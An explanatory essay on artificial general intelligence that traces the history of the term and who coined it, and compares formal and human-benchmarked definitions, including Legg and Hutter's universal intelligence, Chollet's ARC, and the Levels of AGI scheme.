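# Artificial General Intelligence as a Research Field: What the Term Means and Who Counts as a Leader

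## The name "artificial general intelligence" and what it was set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that is competent across a wide range of problems. Most artificial intelligence (AI) programs do one job, such as playing chess or sorting email, and researchers call these narrow AI. People disagree about how wide the range and how competent the machine must be for the term AGI to apply. The term also refers to a line of research, the small community that took up that research in the early 2000s, and what the largest AI companies say they are building. The first AI researchers wanted to build such a machine in the 1950s. Most of their successors put that aim aside for work that looked more tractable, and a few people who wanted to go back to it settled on the name "artificial general intelligence" in about 2002.

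### From thinking machines to single tasks

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 someone would be able to make a machine that thought as well as a person. The job did not look very large to him. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has written about Turing's paper, points out that Turing allowed for sixty programmers working for fifty years, a small effort next to many present-day software systems. In 1956 a group of scientists met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave the field its start. They argued over whether to call their work "artificial intelligence" or "complex information processing", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

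Forecasts from the next two decades described machines that could do almost everything. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, which Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* quotes as typical of that generation. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted that a machine would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Both took "artificial intelligence" to mean general competence, so they had no need to add the word "general".

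By the 1970s, nobody could get a computer to understand the sentences of a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. According to a history in the magazine American Heritage, researchers who had reached dead ends began to limit their goals. Some worked only on vision, some only on robots that could move about, and others on "expert systems", programs that reason with the information of one specialist field such as medical diagnosis. Even with narrower goals, most of the industrial applications of the 1980s failed, and in 1989 the Pentagon gave up on a self-driving battlefield truck. But researchers kept specializing. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and a long-standing AGI researcher, writes in an online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, revised in 2026), that what is now called AI is a set of loosely related subfields with no common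 foundation.

### Narrow AI, and why narrow does not mean weak

The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Wright, 2026, *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*). Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who helped choose the name AGI, pointed out in 2024 on Intel's podcast InTechnology that Deep Blue could not play checkers. He concluded that the intelligence on display was that of the engineers, who had worked out how to make a computer play good chess but had produced nothing that carried over to another game.

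A spam filter sorts incoming email into wanted and unwanted, usually by applying patterns learned from messages that people had marked as junk. It cannot answer the email it lets through. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this better than any human scientist, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, but it does nothing else.

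These programs are all narrow, but they differ enormously in skill. A spam filter makes mistakes that its user would not make, while no person can match AlphaFold at its task. How many kinds of problem a system can handle is therefore a separate measure from how well it handles them. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), gives the pocket calculator as the extreme case, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. He contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Progress on one measure need not bring progress on the other. For example, a program that improves from club player to world champion has not become any broader.

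Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. These models blur the line between narrow and general because predicting the next word is as specific a task as playing chess, yet doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and the trained model can attempt jobs for which nobody trained it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes in Musser's article that AGI arrived with language. Voss disagrees. He considers the mark of general intelligence to be the ability to keep learning new skills with little help, and he complained in 2024 that a language model cannot change after training. Agüera y Arcas is instead judging the range of things a system can attempt, so a system could pass his test and fail Voss's, or the reverse.

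### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

The philosopher John Searle coined "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind. Later writers, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, used the term loosely for something close to AGI. But AGI concerns what a machine can do, so someone who is certain that no computer will ever have a mind can still expect AGI soon.

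"Human-level AI" is an older label for AI that matches people at some stated set of tasks. It overlaps with AGI so much that many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but it specifies a level of ability, whereas AGI refers to a range of abilities. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the newer term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said he also wanted a new term because earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the goal to one favoured way of reaching it, and he wanted to keep the goal without committing to a method.

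Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1964, in a passage reproduced in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An AGI that only matched people would not be superintelligent, but Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence.

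### Who coined the name

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that any of the people involved has found is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, prepared it in 1997 to accompany a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud's main subject was the "assembler", a hypothetical device that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. A country with assemblers could multiply its arsenal in days. If two roughly equal powers both had them, each would feel pressure to start its build-up before the other, and perhaps to strike first.

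Gubrud saw AI as a second route to the same danger. He argued that people, rather than materials or technology, limit how fast a country can produce weapons and wage war, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain would remove that limit and lead to a fully automated war industry, even if assemblers proved impossible.

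The paper therefore defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. These uses range from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud added that the systems need not be conscious, which distinguishes his definition from Searle's strong AI. By Gubrud's definition, a system is general if it can take over whatever job a person was doing.

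The people who made the name famous had not read the paper, so it did not influence them. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, began collecting chapters for a book by researchers who were still trying to build thinking machines. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel came to think it was too provocative and unfair. He was applying machine learning to genomics data at the time, and he said in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)* that this narrow work was real AI too.

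The editors rejected Kurzweil's term "strong AI". Goertzel gives two reasons in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. First, the term implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them and would have been an absurd description of Deep Blue's chess playing. Second, Searle had already given the phrase his own meaning. So Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and they considered "broad", "wide" and "general".

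One of the friends was Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at the New York company Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind. Legg told the story in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Goertzel wanted to write about the old dream of a machine that could learn, reason, use language, do mathematics and perhaps paint a picture. At the time, a typical system did only one thing, such as play poker or turn text into speech. Since generality was the point, Legg suggested putting "general" in the name. Wang, another former employee of Goertzel's, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. The others rejected it because of how the abbreviation GAI would sound in English.

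Another attraction of the chosen order was that psychologists already used "general intelligence", or the g factor, to mean whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. "Artificial general intelligence" reads as the machine version of that. The idea is contested. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Goertzel liked the name "well enough" but never defended it very hard. In the 2011 post he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means, and that "artificial" wrongly suggests a tool.

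The participants disagree about who first suggested the term. Goertzel named Legg in 2011 and again in 2013. In the 2020 podcast interview he was less sure, saying it was either Legg or Voss and that perhaps each of them believes he invented it. Voss says the three of them chose the title together in 2002. Legg remembers proposing it to Goertzel, and in the notes to *The road to AGI* (2022), DeepMind credited him with coining the phrase. All of them were speaking from memory at least nine years later. Still, Goertzel's two earliest accounts match Legg's, so Legg probably made the suggestion. Voss's account could also be true, since it concerns who decided on the title.

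Two dates in these accounts are wrong. Goertzel and Voss both date the book to 2005, but its publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* under 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. The other error is the date Goertzel met Gubrud, who had been working near him in Maryland all along. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's 1997 paper only after the book came out, and they met later. The 2011 post places their meeting at the second AGI conference, "in 2010", while the 2013 interview places it at the 2009 conference in Washington. The series began in 2008 and ran every year, so the second conference was in 2009 and the interview is correct.

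### What the name was for

Wang explains that many of the researchers who adopted the term AGI see it as the original AI, with a "G" added because problem-specific work had taken over the old label. Mitchell, who does not promote the term, describes it in much the same way, as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue by computer scientists who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's main goal. Goertzel and Pennachin made the same point by quoting Minsky's complaint in an interview that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". The two editors wrote that a body of research on general intelligence existed but had received little attention and never had a name, and that they were now naming it. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

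That aim could damage a career. Goertzel told Musser that people would take you for a "nutcase" for merely talking about a machine that could really think. When he and Bruce Klein organised a small first workshop in 2006, Goertzel found that many AI researchers shared this ambition, and that some had projects under way which they did not mention to colleagues for fear of harming their reputations. Legg has said that people saw the subject as the "lunatic fringe" in those years.

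These recollections come from people whose own standing rose as the idea became respectable, and they may make the early days sound lonelier than they were. Wang's chronology is a useful check on them. He writes that between about 2004 and 2007, calls for general-purpose systems came from inside mainstream AI as well as outside it, and phrases like "human-level AI" grew less taboo, though still far from popular. Goertzel gave a consistent account in his interview with Muehlhauser, saying he had thought the cause hopeless until around 2002, when he began to sense a change of attitude. He credits much of the later success to timing, since many researchers wanted to work on the problem but were ashamed to admit it, and the name gave them something to call themselves. He also acknowledged a more practical motive, which was that a higher profile for the subject would make it easier to attract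 money and collaborators for his own projects.

Not everyone working in AI at the time welcomed the term. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, calls it "a pejorative". She thinks the name divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on small problems, even though work on some of those problems, such as game-playing, went on to advance machine intelligence. Language models partly support her objection, since they came out of work on the single task of predicting words.

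Legg meant "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study. People online adopted the term and very soon began asking when AGI would arrive, as though it were something that could be finished. That question requires a more exact definition than the name of a field does, and Legg now says that perhaps he should have supplied one.

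## Definitions that measure generality itself

Legg had already published an exact definition in 2007 with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, though they called it "universal intelligence" rather than AGI. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, chess programs and machines that nobody had built yet, so they could not use human performance as the standard. A few other researchers have also tried to define intelligence with no reference to human performance, or as little as possible. They disagree mainly about whether to measure how well a system does across many problems or how little help it needed to reach that performance.

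### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed informal definitions from psychology and AI into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good its situation is. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess. The reward replaces instructions, as treats do for a dog that would not understand an explanation.

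Legg and Hutter interpreted the "wide range of environments" as every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they could not weight them equally. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10, although a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. People regard 10 as the intelligent answer, so on this reasoning a measure of intelligence should favour agents that prefer simple explanations.

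The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
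- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine", which amounts to a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

If only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two would score 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.5 in all three would score 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375. If the complexities were reversed, the specialist's one good environment would have 3 bits and a weight of only 1/8, so its score would fall to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay the same.

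| Agent | Rewards in the three environments | Score with complexities 1, 2, 3 | Score with complexities 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In the first case the specialist scores higher even though it fails in two environments out of three. The formula has no separate term for breadth, so a specialist can beat a generalist if its speciality is simple enough. Few real specialities are that simple. Chess takes many bits to describe, so Deep Blue's superb play gets a tiny weight, and its failure everywhere else keeps its score low. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

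AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on the scale. They suggested that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input.

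### The choice of reference machine

The reversal in the example reflects a real weakness in the measure. Complexity depends on the reference machine, so an environment that takes one bit to specify in one programming language may take three in another. A theorem guarantees that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for many purposes, but in this formula two bits change a weight by a factor of four, and changes of no more than two bits caused the reversal in the example.

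Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that their measure could rank agents differently if it used a different reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that almost any result is possible with the right choice of machine. For example, the machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment where an agent's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. That agent's score then falls almost to zero, even if the agent is AIXI. A similar construction can give a very high score to any computable strategy, including doing nothing. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

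Defenders of the measure can answer that these machines are rigged and that a sensible person would choose a simple, natural one, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they checked only a few easy cases, in which the order of their own simple agents stayed fairly stable under natural choices. Markus Müller tried to define "natural" by how short a program each machine needs to imitate the others, but Leike and Hutter report that the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. They also considered accepting only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, a standard machine using a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

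Another response is to repair AIXI, which can settle into poor behaviour with a badly chosen machine because it never tries the alternatives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration eases this problem, for example by having the agent act for a time as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. This improves the agent but does not change the weights in the formula, so an agent's score still depends on the machine. Universal intelligence is therefore not an absolute scale, but the objection does not rule out comparing agents on a machine agreed on beforehand.

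Some critics object to the weighting even if the choice of machine is agreed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which there is no particular reason to count simple environments more than complex ones.

Another problem is that nobody can compute the score. Finding K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter candidates will run indefinitely, and no general method can tell whether they would eventually produce the right output. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition and not a test. They compared it to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. For a practical test, they suggested generating programs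 at random, treating each one as an environment, and weighting an agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) later proposed a way to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC puzzles

The Google researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that performance is the wrong thing to count. His definition of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to master new tasks. Voss's demand for a machine that keeps learning new skills with little help is similar, but Chollet gave the idea a formula. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

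(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches on the task. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that was in the system before it started, and experience is the useful new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get by doing what worked in training. If memorising the training examples is enough to pass, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Other things being equal, a system that needed twice as much information to reach the same skill is half as intelligent. The full formula expresses these quantities as lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

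The definition divides by knowledge and experience because developers can use either to raise a program's skill without making it more general. They can write the knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply more training data. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game while learning almost nothing that would carry over to another. His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

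People tend to call a machine intelligent when it plays chess well because they would say the same of a person. Chollet thinks this inference is sound for people, since nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with an ability that would also work on other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way.

Here Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that looks up its answers in an impossibly large table, and wrote that they did not care how it worked, provided that it succeeded in a huge range of environments. By Chollet's formula, the same agent would have almost no intelligence, because its builders put in all the solutions beforehand. Legg and Hutter were interested in what a machine can do, while Chollet wanted to know how it would handle a problem that neither it nor its developers had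 anticipated. A system's record on familiar tasks can show what it can do, but it is very weak evidence of how the system would handle an unanticipated problem.

The choice of definition affects whether existing systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a performance-based definition but failed under one based on skill acquisition. He did all the scoring himself, so these verdicts are less secure than his general point that the definitions measure different quantities.

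Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI, to test for this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver then receives a new input grid and must build the whole output grid, including choosing its height and width. The solver has three attempts and gets no credit for a nearly correct answer. The original set had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private.

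Each feature of the design controls one term in the formula, which makes it hard to reach high skill through prior knowledge or experience alone. The small number of examples limits experience. Each puzzle is different, and developers cannot see the private ones, so neither they nor their systems can prepare answers in advance. To control for prior knowledge, Chollet left out language and facts about the world and relied only on what some developmental psychologists believe infants have from birth: a sense that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry.

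But the original score was the fraction of puzzles solved, which doesn't measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey measured efficiency by cost, whereas the 2019 formula uses information, so the finding doesn't show which system was the better learner in Chollet's sense. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), comes closer to his definition. The solver enters an unfamiliar interactive environment, and its efficiency depends on how many actions it takes to solve the environment. A system beats the benchmark if, on average, it needs no more actions than people do on their first encounter.

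Chollet listed several weaknesses of the first version of ARC. He had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required, some of them might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and psychologists were not sure what knowledge is innate. He also had no evidence yet that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. This last gap is the most serious, because without that evidence a high score could mean only that a system is good at grid puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, also questions the definition. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion consists of that alone.

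### Coping with too little

By 1995, Wang had defined intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has to act before it has all the facts and before it has had time to think through the facts it has. This definition is stricter than Chollet's in one respect, since Chollet's main formula penalizes a system for using more information but not for using more computing time.

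Legg and Hutter thought mentioning limited resources in a definition of intelligence was either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to say so. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they had plenty of computing power. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

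Wang's definition treats scarcity as the condition under which intelligence is needed at all. It does not score intelligence per gram of brain, so the rat, a good objection to that kind of scoring, does not count against it. It differs from Legg and Hutter's definition over AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and would not be an example of intelligence by Wang's definition, though it is the most intelligent agent possible by theirs.

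### The objection that no intelligence is general

Some researchers think that all of this effort has gone into measuring something that does not exist. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the case at length. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

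1. A general intelligence would have to cope with any task, and not just the ones that matter to a particular species.
2. Human beings cannot do this, because evolution fitted them for a small set of tasks that helped them to survive.
3. So a machine that matched people would not be general, and definitions that treat people as the model of generality contradict themselves.
4. A machine that could do literally everything is impossible with finite resources.
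5. AGI is therefore either not general or not achievable, and the field should choose another goal.

To support the second premise, they use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. In their view, humans as a species are bad at chess and do not notice because they compare themselves with each other. People likewise feel general because they cannot see the tasks they are unable to do.

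The fourth premise rests partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, because all methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter had already answered this in 2007, since their measure does not weight problems equally. Chollet likewise pointed out that the problems that come up in our universe are not an even sample of all conceivable ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This is true of a system that must prepare for every task in advance, but not of one that learns each task as it comes up.

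Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disputed the second premise in December 2025. They said that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right on this point, because an ability that depends on unlimited memory doesn't describe anyone's actual intelligence well.

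Chollet's reply is better because it concedes the second premise and still avoids the conclusion. In 2019 he had collected his own examples of human narrowness. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but terrible at finding the longest one, and they can't find their way in four dimensions. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than evolution "prepared" anyone for, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. We call such a person generally fit without meaning fit for everything. General intelligence is likewise a matter of degree that depends on how wide a range of tasks a system can learn and how efficiently it learns them.

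Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. This is true only if one accepts their first premise, which is a decision about how to use the word "general". A general hospital does not treat every illness, and nobody thinks its name is a mistake. Their objection works against the claim that people, or machines like them, have unlimited scope, but not against the claim that one system is more general than another.

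The goal they propose instead, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is also fairly close to what others call AGI. An SAI system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills, and they acknowledge that Chollet's definition is the most similar to theirs. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, and they could be right about it whatever "general" means. They expect a specialist to beat an all-rounder at any given job, partly because training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. For example, they would not want the same AI to predict protein structures and do the laundry.

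### General relative to which tasks?

All of these researchers have to decide which tasks count, and how much. Legg and Hutter do this by choosing a reference machine, and Chollet by setting a range of tasks and a value for each. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI to tasks with "utility", which they leave others to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the decision cannot be avoided, and that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning unless one also specifies a family of tasks, a distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, data and time.

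The proof uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system can satisfy the definition of AGI if the distribution contains only the first task, but fails if it contains only the second. Similarly, in the three-environment example, the agents stayed the same and only the weights changed. However, nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality. The proof shows that the verdict can depend on the distribution, but not how often it would change between two distributions that a reasonable person might choose.

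Majumdar also argues that AGI status is fragile. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of the tasks it meets, and the system always fails on one particular task. If that task comes to make up 6% of the total, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar calls the necessary change "arbitrarily small", which is too strong. The change can be tiny if the system is already at the 5% limit, but a system that had been failing on none of the tasks it met would lose its status only after a shift of more than five percentage points. Still, a system that qualifies on one mix of tasks may not qualify on a slightly different mix, so anyone who announces an AGI should say what mix they used.

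Someone still has to choose the mix of tasks. In 2019, Chollet argued for tasks that matter to people, rejecting Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human frame of reference. He wrote that other kinds of intelligence might exist and be valuable, but that researchers can currently approach and meaningfully assess only this range of tasks.

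## Definitions that take human beings as the yardstick

Most current definitions of AGI go further than Chollet and make human performance the pass mark. This leaves a lot open, even though it sounds simpler than adding up scores over all computable environments. Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, make a similar complaint about the definitions that AI companies use. For example, when Google DeepMind writes that AGI is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person, or the average of all people. Some definitions also don't make clear whether a machine must already be doing the work or only be able to do it.

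### Professions and tasks in expert surveys

Researchers who ask experts when AGI will arrive have to define it in the question. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They presumably meant a typical member of each profession, since most people could not work as dentists, but their wording could also mean a typical person from the general population.

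Katja Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition in a later series of surveys. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and called this "high-level machine intelligence". "Every task" includes physical tasks, and machines don't qualify if people still do even one task better or more cheaply. The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

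In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But both survey questions asked about feasibility, and they differed mainly in that one concerned tasks and the other occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and much of the 69-year gap must come from how people responded to the wording. Anyone who quotes a survey date for "AGI" should therefore include the question that was asked.

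### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". By this definition, a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without step-by-step supervision. The charter does not specify which humans, but the natural comparison is with the people who do the work now.

"Most" is harder to interpret because it could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages paid. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoids this ambiguity in his proposed test for a related goal, which he calls "transformative AI". As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it based on its work without knowing it was an AI. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

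The charter's wording also seems to cover physical work, since people pay for building and nursing. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can drop research that is too difficult for now and still consider it part of the goal.

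Morris and colleagues raise two objections to the definition itself. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market value. And a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, so laws or public opinion could prevent a capable machine from qualifying. The second objection is stronger against measuring AGI by profit, as a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did, than against the charter, because a machine can outperform people in a trial before anyone deploys it.

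Sarma and colleagues use a definition close to the charter's, but they require only performance "at or above human level" and leave out autonomy. Both changes make AGI easier to reach. OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but researchers still quote the charter's 2018 definition.

### Levels of AGI

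Morris and colleagues wanted to replace a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scheme, "Levels of AGI", has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance.

| Level | Required performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems in 2023 |
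|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

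From the second level up, the comparison group depends on the task. A system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, a system that gives legal advice would be compared with lawyers. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some.

The scheme requires the ability to learn new skills, since nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance, but it does not require physical work. A system that demonstrates the required abilities counts as an AGI even if its makers never release it.

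Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions correspond to Competent AGI and that OpenAI's corresponds to Exceptional AGI. But OpenAI's charter does not specify a percentile, and a system at the 60th percentile would already outperform most of the people doing a job.

They do not say which tasks make up the range or how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people also fail at many things and are still generally intelligent. That is stricter than the word "most" in their definition, which a system could satisfy by passing 60% of the tasks. They suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Until someone builds one, it is easier to show that a system is not an AGI, by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot, than to show that it is.

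### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as "a well-educated adult". It spells out that standard in a list of tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests.

Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of mental test and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory arranges these groups in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one standard version and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch.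 They wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

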